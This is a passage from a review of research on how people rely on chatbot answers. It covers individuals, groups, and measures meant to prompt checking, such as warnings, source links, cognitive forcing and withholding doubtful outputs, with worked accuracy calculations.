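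The researchers also varied how warm the chatbot sounded. Half of the participants saw neutral answers, and the others saw the same answers with emojis, an enthusiastic opening ("Amazing question!") and a friendly offer of more help. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, after allowing for differences such as trust, but this result was only modestly significant (p = 0.03) and needs repeating. Warmth did not measurably change how much people checked. Nor did it significantly reduce accuracy, possibly because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer often chose another wrong option.

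Some participants openly described their reliance on the chatbot, including one who used ChatGPT throughout the day and said "I kind of blindly trust it". But those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, even when it was right. They acted in line with their poor rating of the chatbot, which is the opposite of a rating-use gap. However, participants gave these ratings after each question, so some may have found a website that contradicted the chatbot and only then decided that the question had been too hard for it.

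People who were more familiar with AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they were no more likely to check. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the overconfidence Fernandes and colleagues found, because a person can be good at spotting wrong answers and still overestimate how many they have caught.

The experiment shows that people can rely on a chatbot even when web search is available to them. It had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show that the chatbot made people search less. Most people who started the study dropped out when they had to install the browser extension, and those who stayed may not be typical.

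### Whether visible mistakes reduce later use

In most of these experiments, participants never learned that the AI had been wrong. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, made the AI's errors obvious. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Participants could compare each result with a sketch of the intended diagram, and afterwards saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, which was one, three or five times depending on the group.

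Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants had expected the same success rate on the new diagrams and cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Visible mistakes therefore made people less willing to use the tool, but bids fell by only 6 cents between the best and worst records, while the value of using the tool fell by 20.

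Most of the mismatch between bids and the tool's apparent value arose when the tool was reliable, because people bid far less than it seemed to be worth. They had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's. After five errors, people bid close to the tool's apparent value. Paying 21 cents for an even chance of winning 50 cents is reasonable, so this is another case where it can be sensible to use a tool that often fails.

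Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple tasks seems unpredictable. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which is not a significant difference. People who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after seeing five errors on easy diagrams, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis. People who followed AI more closely may already have expected it to fail at simple tasks.

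These errors were also unusually easy to notice. A person who asks a chatbot for the speed of sound has no rough idea of the right answer to compare with its reply, and may conclude that it made no mistakes.

### When the AI is usually right

Most of these experiments made the AI wrong far more often than current chatbots are on ordinary questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were frequently correct on all but the hardest question. Answering with help from one of these models would often have been better than saying "I don't know." Yazan and colleagues had planned to take their questions from a collection that earlier chatbots had answered badly, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote five of the six themselves.

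Shaw and Nave's results allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be for access to help on average. Access raised accuracy by 25.2 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong. For a chatbot that is right with probability r, the average change is

25.2r − 14.3(1 − r)

This is positive whenever r is above about 0.36. At r = 0.9, access would raise accuracy by about 21 points, from 46% to 67%. A person who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. With a chatbot this good, people would therefore lose more accuracy by ignoring it than by following it too readily. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes a similar shortfall in two experiments, in which 89 people made less use of seven artificial advisers than they could have.

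The estimate assumes that people would treat a chatbot that is right 90% of the time the same way they treated one that was right half the time. They would probably follow the more accurate chatbot more often. This would raise their average accuracy, but they could also miss more of the chatbot's remaining errors. Skitka's participants, for example, followed most of the few wrong directives from a generally accurate aid.

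Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and people accept 80% of its wrong answers, they act on a wrong answer about 4 times in 100. That rate may be acceptable for film trivia but far too high for drug doses.

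## Groups that share a chatbot

In a group, one person may ask the chatbot, another may judge its answer and a third may act on it. A project team member might paste in a chatbot's paragraph that seems fine to them, while a colleague thinks it is poor but leaves it in. The group has then used an output that one of its members rates badly, which is the nearest group equivalent of the rating-use gap. The group also uses the paragraph if the colleague objects and is overruled, but in that case the colleague has acted in line with their opinion.

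Few studies record both what a group thinks of a chatbot's output and whether the group uses it. The closest ones use interviews, surveys and observation, and don't count how often groups used output they thought was poor. Larger experiments have mostly measured other things, such as whether a chatbot that guides a discussion leads to better decisions.

### Groups that criticised a chatbot and used it

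*Exploring Teachers' Perspectives on Using Conversational AI Agents for Group Collaboration* (Ravi, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest example, a workshop for 33 schoolteachers. They worked in groups of three with Phoenix, a voice agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini that joined the conversation through a laptop in the middle of the table. In the main task, the teachers imagined an emergency at sea and spent five minutes alone ranking the items they would salvage, then 15 minutes agreeing on a group ranking. Phoenix had its own ranking and could argue for it.

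Some teachers had a low opinion of Phoenix's contributions. One said it "contributed on a lower intellectual level than we did". Another complained that it ranked fishing kits highly without considering the sea conditions after a storm or how long survivors would take to learn to fish. Yet groups also asked Phoenix to settle disagreements, and some changed their rankings to match its suggestions. One group couldn't decide between a rope, a fishing kit and a shaving mirror, so they asked Phoenix and changed their priorities because of its answer.

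Ravi and colleagues mostly quote one set of teachers criticising Phoenix and another deferring to it, so it is unclear how often the same people did both. One teacher who described both said the group did not trust Phoenix as much as a human, but "We let her pick the order because it wasn't that essential". The teacher thought they would not have done so if it had really been a matter of life or death.

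Ravi and colleagues interpret the deference as automation bias and suggest that the teachers' trust was miscalibrated. That may be true of some groups, but this teacher's explanation is more about the low stakes. A group loses little by accepting a doubtful answer when nobody has a strong view about the order and nothing depends on it.

A tie-breaker also doesn't need to be very good. If two options seem about equally attractive, a coin toss would do, and a chatbot that is slightly better than a coin is an improvement. Groups may prefer the chatbot because it gives reasons, or because neither side has to give in. The workshop tested neither explanation, because no group used a coin or a human outsider. A chatbot can also seem more neutral than it is. One teacher noticed that Phoenix had an essentially fixed list of priorities, so groups that consulted it repeatedly would have drifted towards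 the same ranking.

Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, observed 18 pairs of people in video discussions with a voice agent called Lisa. The researchers designed Lisa to take part uninvited and push gently for its own preferences. In one arrangement, Lisa stayed at a virtual table with the pair throughout. In a second, it waited outside until someone invited it in, and either person could send it out again. In the third, each person could consult it only in a private room.

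When pairs could send Lisa out, most kept the agent at the table for the rest of the discussion. Some did so even when they were visibly frustrated, partly to save themselves a small effort, because "sending her out didn't really feel worth it". But keeping Lisa did not necessarily mean following its suggestions, and pairs often ignored it once they agreed with each other.

Sending Lisa out could also require negotiating with one's partner. One participant gave in, saying "I don't want her in [but] you can invite her". Someone who notices a flaw in a group's draft may also stay silent to avoid friction, because reopening the draft makes work for colleagues and may embarrass its writer. This is plausible, but Johnson and colleagues studied live conversations, not drafts, and did not measure how much the wish to avoid friction affected anyone's decisions.

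Participants said they challenged Lisa more politely in front of a partner than they would have in private, because they worried about what the partner would think. Even so, pairs questioned and disagreed with Lisa more in the shared conversation than in the private rooms, where it tended to affirm whatever they proposed. One pair had agreed on an activity about cultural experiences, but after consulting Lisa separately, they came back talking about trade.

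Student software teams sometimes discover that an output is poor only after using it. *LLMs Integration in Software Engineering Team Projects* (2024) reports complaints from students whose teammates had added AI-generated code without understanding it or telling anyone where it came from. One student called the result "subpar code that made no sense", and another wrote "I spent hours fixing code that was written by AI". The students who criticized the code were not the ones who had added it, so these may not be cases of people using answers they judged to be poor. Even so, adding the code saved one member effort but left a teammate with extra work.

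Students may also dislike what a chatbot does to their group even if they think its answers are excellent, because good answers can replace discussion. In a 2023 class survey reported in *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024), 33 of 44 students on a compulsory course said ChatGPT made group work less rewarding, compared with 17 of 39 on an elective course. One student wrote that there was "less discussion and more asking to ChatGPT". The instructor responded by cutting the groups from four students to two.

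### Planning teams with their own experts

A group may have less use for a chatbot when one of its members already knows the answer. In *Human-Machine Planning* (2025), Chapa and Cantu describe exercises at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, where teams of officers practised planning military operations. In four of the five exercises during the 2024–2025 academic year, a few students had access to a large language model.

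The earlier exercises used small teams, so students often had to play roles outside their own specialities. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to use the model when assigned to plan supplies or information operations. The final exercise had larger staffs, and many students could work in their own fields. They felt little need for the model, and when they consulted it, its output was "often seen as redundant rather than complementary". Students also tended to ask one another instead of the model.

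In this case, people with a low opinion of the output used it less, which is the opposite of the rating-use gap. Output that only repeats what an expert already knows may be correct, but it saves no work, so the experts had no convenience to weigh against its faults. A team that includes experts can also correct the model's mistakes, but only if the experts look at its output. Students were most eager to use it on the subjects they knew least about, where they were least likely to notice an error.

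The evidence is weak, because Chapa and Cantu give no figures and several things changed between the exercises. The article says that early enthusiasm turned to frustration, so some students may have lost interest in the tool by the final exercise. Use also fell in the later steps of the planning process, while students who kept using the model reported better answers. They may have learned to use it well, or the dissatisfied users may have stopped using it.

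Chapa and Cantu recommend that planning teams build AI output into their work at set checkpoints. This might stop experts from overlooking a useful suggestion. It would also require teams to use the model whatever they thought of it, so high use would no longer be a sign that members found it helpful.

### When members share the loss

The model for individuals can show why a group might accept an answer that it ought to check. Suppose five people are responsible for a report containing a chatbot's number. If the number is wrong, they share a loss of 100 equally, so each member loses 20. As before, the chatbot is right 60% of the time and a member 90% of the time, the calculation takes 30 units of effort, and a check takes 12.

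| Option | Average cost to the member who decides | Average cost to the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unchecked | 8 | 40 |
| Do the work | 32 | 40 |
| Check first | 24.8 | 28 |

The group does best when one member checks the chatbot's number. But that member does all the work, an average of 24 units of effort including the calculations needed when the chatbot is wrong, while the other four get most of the benefit. A member who considers only what they themselves gain and lose would accept the number without checking.

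For one person alone, checking became the best option at a loss of about 67. In a group of five that splits the loss equally, each member's share must reach that level, so the total loss must exceed about 333. Between those two totals, a check would benefit the group, but no member has a selfish reason to make it. Even two people sharing a loss of 100 have this problem, because each would lose only 50.

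If the five members produced five such reports and took turns checking them, one each, the average burden per member would be 5.6 per report, compared with 8 if nobody checked. But each member would still save effort by skipping their turn, so the others would need a way to know the check had been done.

Expertise can also solve the problem. Suppose one member could check the number with 2 units of effort and redo the calculation with 5. Checking, and recalculating when necessary, would take 4.8 units on average, less than the 8-unit loss from accepting the number. It would be in that member's own interest to check, and everyone else would benefit.

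The example applies only when members divide the loss. When a team project receives a single grade, each student gets the full bad grade and so has as much personal reason to check as a student working alone. People also care about their colleagues and reputations, which makes them more willing to check than the table implies. Researchers do not appear to have tested the effect of shared losses with chatbots, for example by varying how a group divides the loss from an error.

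Social loafing, or making less effort when others share the task, is a separate problem that can occur even when nobody's loss shrinks. If a member in the example thinks there is an even chance that a colleague will check the number, the member's expected cost from accepting it falls from 8 to 4.4. If all five reason this way, nobody checks the number, though each believes that somebody probably has.

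### Crews and second monitors before chatbots

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person reduces automation bias in aviation by comparing two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were no less likely to miss events that the automated aid failed to report (omission errors) or to follow directives that contradicted other information (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. People can learn to check a recommendation against the gauges, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid gives no alert.

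Parallel studies with students and professional pilots also found automation bias in crews, even with improved displays and training to verify the automation. These results don't show why the second person didn't help. Each crew member may have relied on the other, or both may have been busy with the same tasks and looking at the same screen.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey studied the first explanation more directly. Their 36 participants did three tasks modelled on the control room of a chemical plant, including monitoring a highly reliable automated process. Some monitored it alone, while others shared the monitoring. In a similar experiment with 46 participants, those who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same process checked it less than those working alone and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Participants with a crewmate checked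 more if they expected their own monitoring performance to be tracked and reported back to them.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments on the same problem. However, social loafing doesn't have to cancel the benefit of a second monitor. If two people each catch 80% of failures independently, together they catch 96%, because both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If loafing reduces each person's rate to 60%, the pair still catches 84%, more than one person working at 80%. The advantage disappears only when each person's rate falls below about 55%.

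This calculation depends on the two people making their mistakes independently. If the same reassuring display misleads both, a second person adds much less. A chatbot's fluent explanation could mislead a whole group in the same way, although the group can discuss it, which these operators had little chance to do. The older experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that adding people is enough, but they don't show how groups treat chatbot answers.

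### Checking chatbot output in student teams

In *Less Deliberate in Teams*, Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 96 students in a university data analysis course after three individual homework assignments and three stages of a team project. About 84% used a language model for the homework. In the first stage of the project, when teams chose a topic and looked for data, 40% used one, but this rose to 75% and 78% in the later stages, which involved programming.

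Among students who used a model, the share who ran tests on its output fell from 59.5% in homework to 20.5% in team work. The share who reported no checking at all rose from 3.7% to 8.1%. This looks like social loafing. Nizamani and colleagues suggest that students may have assumed a teammate would catch the errors, but they did not test this explanation.

The rise in unchecked output comes mostly from the first stage, when there was no code to test. Eight of the 38 students who used a model at that stage did no checking. Based on the published percentages, only about 7 of 147 did none in the two programming stages, roughly 5%, which is close to the homework figure. The first stage does not explain the fall in testing as easily, because even in the programming stages only about 22% of students who used a model ran tests.

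Some of that fall could reflect a sensible division of labour. If one student tests all of a team's code, the others will truthfully report that they ran no tests, even though all the code was checked. A better measure would be whether anyone in the team had tested each piece of code. The final stage also included a written report and a presentation, so some students may have used a model for writing rather than code. Because students weren't asked how good they thought the output was, the survey provides evidence about checking but doesn't show whether they used answers they doubted.

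Working in a team also led some students to stop using language models. Of 95 students, 18 mostly used them for homework but not for team work, while only three did the reverse. Perhaps one teammate wrote the prompts for everyone, students didn't want teammates to see them using AI, or teammates were a better source of help, as they were for the officers in the planning exercises.

Johnson and colleagues measured a different kind of loafing by asking participants whether they had left work to the agent, Lisa. Participants assigned strong preferences reported less loafing when Lisa was always present than when they had to invite it in or visit it privately. Their partners, who had more flexible preferences, reported no difference. The result is borderline, since the paper gives a p-value of 0.046 but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.056. No participants worked alone with Lisa, so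 the experiment can't show whether having a human partner made people leave more work to the agent.

Teammates who don't know how much of the work came from a chatbot may not know what to check. *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (2026) followed 103 pairs of students through a software engineering project. The more pairs misjudged each other's AI use early in the project, the lower their final scores tended to be, especially if their previous programming results had been weak. Poor communication could explain both the misjudgements and the low scores, so telling partners about AI use might not have raised anyone's mark.

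A colleague's second opinion can also come from the same chatbot. In interviews with 17 computing students for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), students described asking classmates for help and receiving AI output or advice to ask the AI. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer might ask a friend, who consults a similar chatbot and returns with the same mistake. The apparent agreement could then remove a justified doubt. The interviews show that students pass along AI answers, but not how often this leads a group into error.

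### Effects of chatbot facilitators on decisions

A group can also use a chatbot to manage its discussion without asking it for an answer. Researchers often test this with a "hidden profile" task, in which each member has some information that the others lack. The group can reliably identify the best option only if members pool what they know, but groups tend to discuss mostly facts that everyone already has.

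In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a task of this kind, in which they had to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. In two-thirds of the groups, a facilitator built on GPT-5 followed the text chat. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The facilitator was not told the candidates' qualities or which candidate was best.

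Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did so (57%), whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Part of this large improvement may have come from more agreement rather than better judgement, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitation made unanimous votes of any kind much more likely.

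*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) found no such improvement in a larger experiment, in which 281 groups of five chose a host city for an international sporting event. Some groups had a GPT-4o facilitator, which sent a message every 90 seconds and answered when anyone addressed it. Others had a human facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, or no help. The chatbot got groups to share more information, but neither it nor the human facilitator significantly improved their decisions.

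The results may have differed because of what members believed at the start. In the hiring task, each member's information favoured a different candidate, so the group had to discuss the choice. In the city task, everyone's information favoured the same wrong city, so members had to give up a shared opinion. Córdova and colleagues attribute their better result partly to their facilitator's design, which had it intervene when the conversation seemed to need it. The two experiments also differed in group size and AI model, so it is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

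If every member of a group consults the same chatbot before a meeting, they may all arrive with the same wrong answer, as the participants in the city task did. A facilitator that encourages everyone to speak would then mostly bring out more support for that answer. Neither experiment tested this, because the participants' initial opinions came from information sheets.

Discussion can help people correct one another. In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 49 freelancers read 14 news articles and tried to identify which of three paragraphs in each was machine-written. They first worked alone, then discussed the same articles in groups of two or three. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 54.8% in ordinary groups, and from 48.9% to 57.4% in groups with a chatbot that asked questions to encourage reasoning. The difference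 between the two kinds of group was not statistically significant.

The gain of about nine points suggests that other people can correct what one person misses, although some of it may have come from seeing the articles a second time. The result is only partly relevant to reliance, because participants knew that one paragraph was artificial and had to find it, whereas a team reading a chatbot's report is not told to look for faults.

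### Ratings of chatbot facilitators

People's satisfaction with these chatbots is weak evidence of whether the chatbots improved decisions. In the hiring experiment, participants rated the facilitator that wrote to the whole group above the private one on all eight questions, and seven of the differences were significant, but both versions led to the same number of correct decisions. Groups with a facilitator were right far more often than groups without one, yet their members rated the discussion no better.

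*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) similarly found little difference in satisfaction when groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 without a chatbot facilitator and 4.5 with either of two kinds. People can also be satisfied with a discussion while doubting the chatbot's part in it. In a comparison of AI models, groups facilitated by Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its productivity 3.1 on average, compared with 4.2 for GPT-5 mini and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but were just as satisfied overall.

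A chatbot that supports dissent can make the dissenter less comfortable. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into 24 groups of four. Three members of each group played senior staff, and one played a junior colleague who disagreed with them. When a chatbot posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere became more flexible and satisfaction rose. In another version, the junior member could also send objections privately to the chatbot, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Junior members took part more in this version, but felt less safe and less satisfied.

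The researchers set out to measure safety, engagement, satisfaction and mental workload, not whether the groups made better choices. The junior members were also disagreeing with their senior colleagues. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer after senior colleagues have accepted it would face much the same pressure, but might be reluctant to raise the objection through another chatbot.

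## Measures that make people check

Several measures are intended to make people check a chatbot's answers. Warning labels are meant to change what people believe about the chatbot, links to sources make checking easier, and a rule that people must answer first makes them think about the question before they see the chatbot's answer. Feedback and payment for accuracy also help somewhat in experiments, but chatbot users seldom get either.

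Warnings may do little for people who already distrust the output, because they may still feel that a possible error matters too little to justify the effort of checking. Trust calibration, which means matching people's trust in a system to its accuracy, has the same limitation.

This argument comes from the cost model, not from a direct test. The main experiments on these measures didn't recruit people who distrusted AI, and all of them tested people working alone.

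### Warnings and statements of uncertainty

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a warning with two stronger measures. About 400 online participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time.

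One group saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might not know the full context. A third group saw advice with highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group saw reasoning that supported an answer without stating it. The table shows how often participants adopted advice that differed from their first answer on the logic questions.

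| | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

All three measures made people accept less wrong advice, although the reminder's effect was borderline (p = 0.05). Highlighting and implied answers also seemed to make people accept less right advice. Those drops would matter if they were real, but they were not statistically significant. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted.

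The reminder did not significantly lower participants' ratings of the advice's accuracy, so it may have worked by prompting them to check rather than by making them more suspicious. If so, the result may not contradict the idea that warnings do little, and a reminder could also help someone who already distrusts the chatbot. The effect may not last, because people tend to stop noticing a warning that appears on every answer, and each participant saw this one only four times. With the jars, none of the measures significantly improved the ratio.

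Participants rated the advice as less helpful when any of the three measures was used. Highlighting also slowed their reading and lowered their ratings of the advice's accuracy. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about highlighted advice than when they made the right one. A language model may give a word a low probability because another phrasing would have worked as well, so highlighting can draw attention to harmless words and away from a confidently stated mistake.

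Chatbots can also express uncertainty in ordinary language, but this seems to have little effect on how people reply. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, when an answer contained hedges such as "might", users were about 10% more likely to ask for support, relative to carrying on, and about 4% more likely to dispute the answer. Chatbots may hedge most in answers that people would have queried anyway, so the wording may not have caused even these small differences.

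### Source links and verification buttons

A source link can help a distrustful user more than a warning can, because it makes doubts easier to act on. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested links with 308 American adults, who used a language model to help answer difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The model was right half the time, and some of its answers came with an explanation, three links, or both.

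When there was no explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, while agreement with right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%. The rise was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was. Links therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations increased agreement with both, so they mostly made answers more convincing.

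Participants spent longer on questions when they had links. On questions the model got wrong, they spent an average of 1.39 minutes with links and 0.89 minutes without them. On questions it got right, they spent 1.24 minutes with links and 1.05 minutes without them.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. People who open links may be more careful in general, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

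Links can also falsely reassure people who don't open them. Adding links to the model's wrong answers raised participants' average confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although only 31.8% of those answers were correct. Some participants said an answer seemed more credible just because it had links. The links in this experiment mostly led to accurate and relevant pages, but a chatbot could gain the same credibility by citing pages that don't support its claims. Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the claim.

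A verification button requires less work than reading a source. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one of several sample prompts and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was, and randomly assigned participants to one of four designs:

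- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a verification button that participants had to click before continuing
- the same kind of button, but optional

A more conversational assistant made the false information more credible. The researchers attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State article, reports that the warning icon alone was not enough to counter this effect. Trust fell only among participants who clicked a button to verify the answer, which nearly half of those with the option did.

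This fits the view that people need to check an answer, not just learn that it might be wrong. However, people who chose to click may have already doubted the answer, so the group that had to click provides a fairer test. The assistant also gave only false information, so the experiment can't show whether a verification button makes people doubt true answers. The experiment measured how credible people found the information, not whether they would use it, and people who already doubt a chatbot's answers may still use them even if they come to find them less credible.

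The optional button's main weakness is that about half of the participants ignored it, even though checking took only a click. Making the click compulsory solves that problem but adds a step to every answer, including the many that need no checking. People may also learn to click without reading the result, which an experiment with a single answer would not detect.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

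Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people must think before they can accept its advice, for example by giving their own answer first. Medicine and aviation used the idea earlier, in checklists and in pauses that make a doctor consider a second diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement that would taste similar. A simulated AI advised them and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately, with an explanation and sometimes a statement of how confident it was. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The effects of these three forms of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined their results.

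| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people much less likely to follow the AI to the wrong ingredient, but it hardly changed their overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing and 72% without it. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so a small loss on those cancelled most of a large gain on the rest. Wrong advice still hurt participants under cognitive forcing, since those with no AI did far better on the questions the AI got wrong.

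Participants rated the system as more complex with cognitive forcing (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They trusted it slightly less (3.72, compared with 3.91), but this difference was not significant, and neither was the difference in how much they wanted to use it.

In theory, answering first should help close the rating-use gap, especially when people have some confidence in their own answers. A student who has already calculated the speed of sound saves no work by accepting the chatbot's number, and has little reason to prefer it if they distrust the chatbot. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, many participants answered first and still followed an advisor they rated poorly, probably because they were unsure of their own answers. Answering first also removes the saved effort that makes chatbots attractive, so people who can choose may switch to a chatbot that answers immediately.

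Tests of cognitive forcing with language models have produced weaker results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five office tasks. Three of the five contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some participants identified assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if an important step changed or failed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

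None of these exercises significantly reduced participants' acceptance of flawed drafts compared with the control group. The researchers conclude that the assumptions exercise was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but it clearly outperformed only the what-if exercise. Their statistical model also associated the assumptions exercise with less accurate feedback than in the control group, although the raw averages showed more accurate feedback, so even its advantage over the what-if exercise is uncertain.

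The exercises may have come too late, because participants had already seen a finished draft and so weren't forming an independent view of how to do the task. The control group also had to rate how ready the draft was before giving feedback, which could have made them more critical and reduced the difference the exercises could make.

The exercises did not significantly increase overall workload, but one interviewee said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process". People's opinions of a forcing measure are a poor guide to whether it works. Participants rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

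Other results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias and contribute to alert fatigue, in which doctors who see too many prompts stop paying attention to them.

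### Withholding doubtful answers

In selective prediction, an AI system withholds outputs that are likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to the person. People then have no convenient answer to accept, even if they don't want to do the work. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

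Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, a serious breathing problem. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause it, alone or in combination, and each needs a different treatment. The clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, an AI model estimated how likely each condition was. About half of the clinicians saw all of the estimates. For the others, the system replaced the model's wrong estimates, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

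The table covers treatment decisions for the conditions on which the system would withhold its estimate.

| | No AI | Estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the estimates prevented almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed needed treatment about as often as when they saw the estimates, and more often than when they worked without AI. Overall accuracy was five points higher than when the estimates were shown, though the researchers did not test this difference. It was still seven points lower than without AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

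Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have interpreted a withheld estimate as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The clinicians had ticked a box confirming that they understood it didn't mean that, but they may not have kept this in mind. The estimates still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other conditions. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure may feel that it explains the patient's symptoms and stop considering pneumonia.

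Experience with decision-support tools may help. Among clinicians who had used them before, false negatives were 2 points higher with withheld estimates than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the others. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

The new blind spot could be more dangerous than the errors it replaces, because failing to treat acute respiratory failure may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily. A real system would probably also do worse than this one, because it would have to predict which of its outputs are wrong. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which estimates to withhold, so they withheld every wrong estimate, and only about 11% of the withheld estimates were right.

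Withholding some advice can also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes abstained. When the AI sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves experts were more likely to accept the advice they did get, apparently because they did not have to keep comparing the AI's judgement with their own. People who considered themselves less expert tended to accept less of the advice.

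The AI abstained at random and its advice was always appropriate, so the less expert participants were rejecting good advice. A system that withholds doubtful answers could therefore lead the people who most need its good advice to reject it.

### When rejecting more advice lowers accuracy

The results from the logic questions show how a measure can make people accept fewer wrong answers but also lower their total accuracy. Suppose a chatbot disagrees with people's first answers to 100 questions, and people adopt its advice at the rates in that experiment. People who reject correct advice are wrong, and we can generously assume that people who reject wrong advice are right.

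If the chatbot is right on 90 of the 100 questions, people given plain advice get 0.66 × 90 + 0.44 × 10 = 63.8 right on average. If the chatbot only implies its answer, they get 0.58 × 90 + 0.63 × 10 = 58.5 right. They adopt fewer wrong answers, but they lose more by rejecting right ones.

| | Correct answers if the chatbot is right on 50 | Correct answers if the chatbot is right on 90 |
|---|---|---|
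| Plain advice | 55.0 | 63.8 |
| Reminder to verify | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 57.0 | 53.0 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 60.5 | 58.5 |

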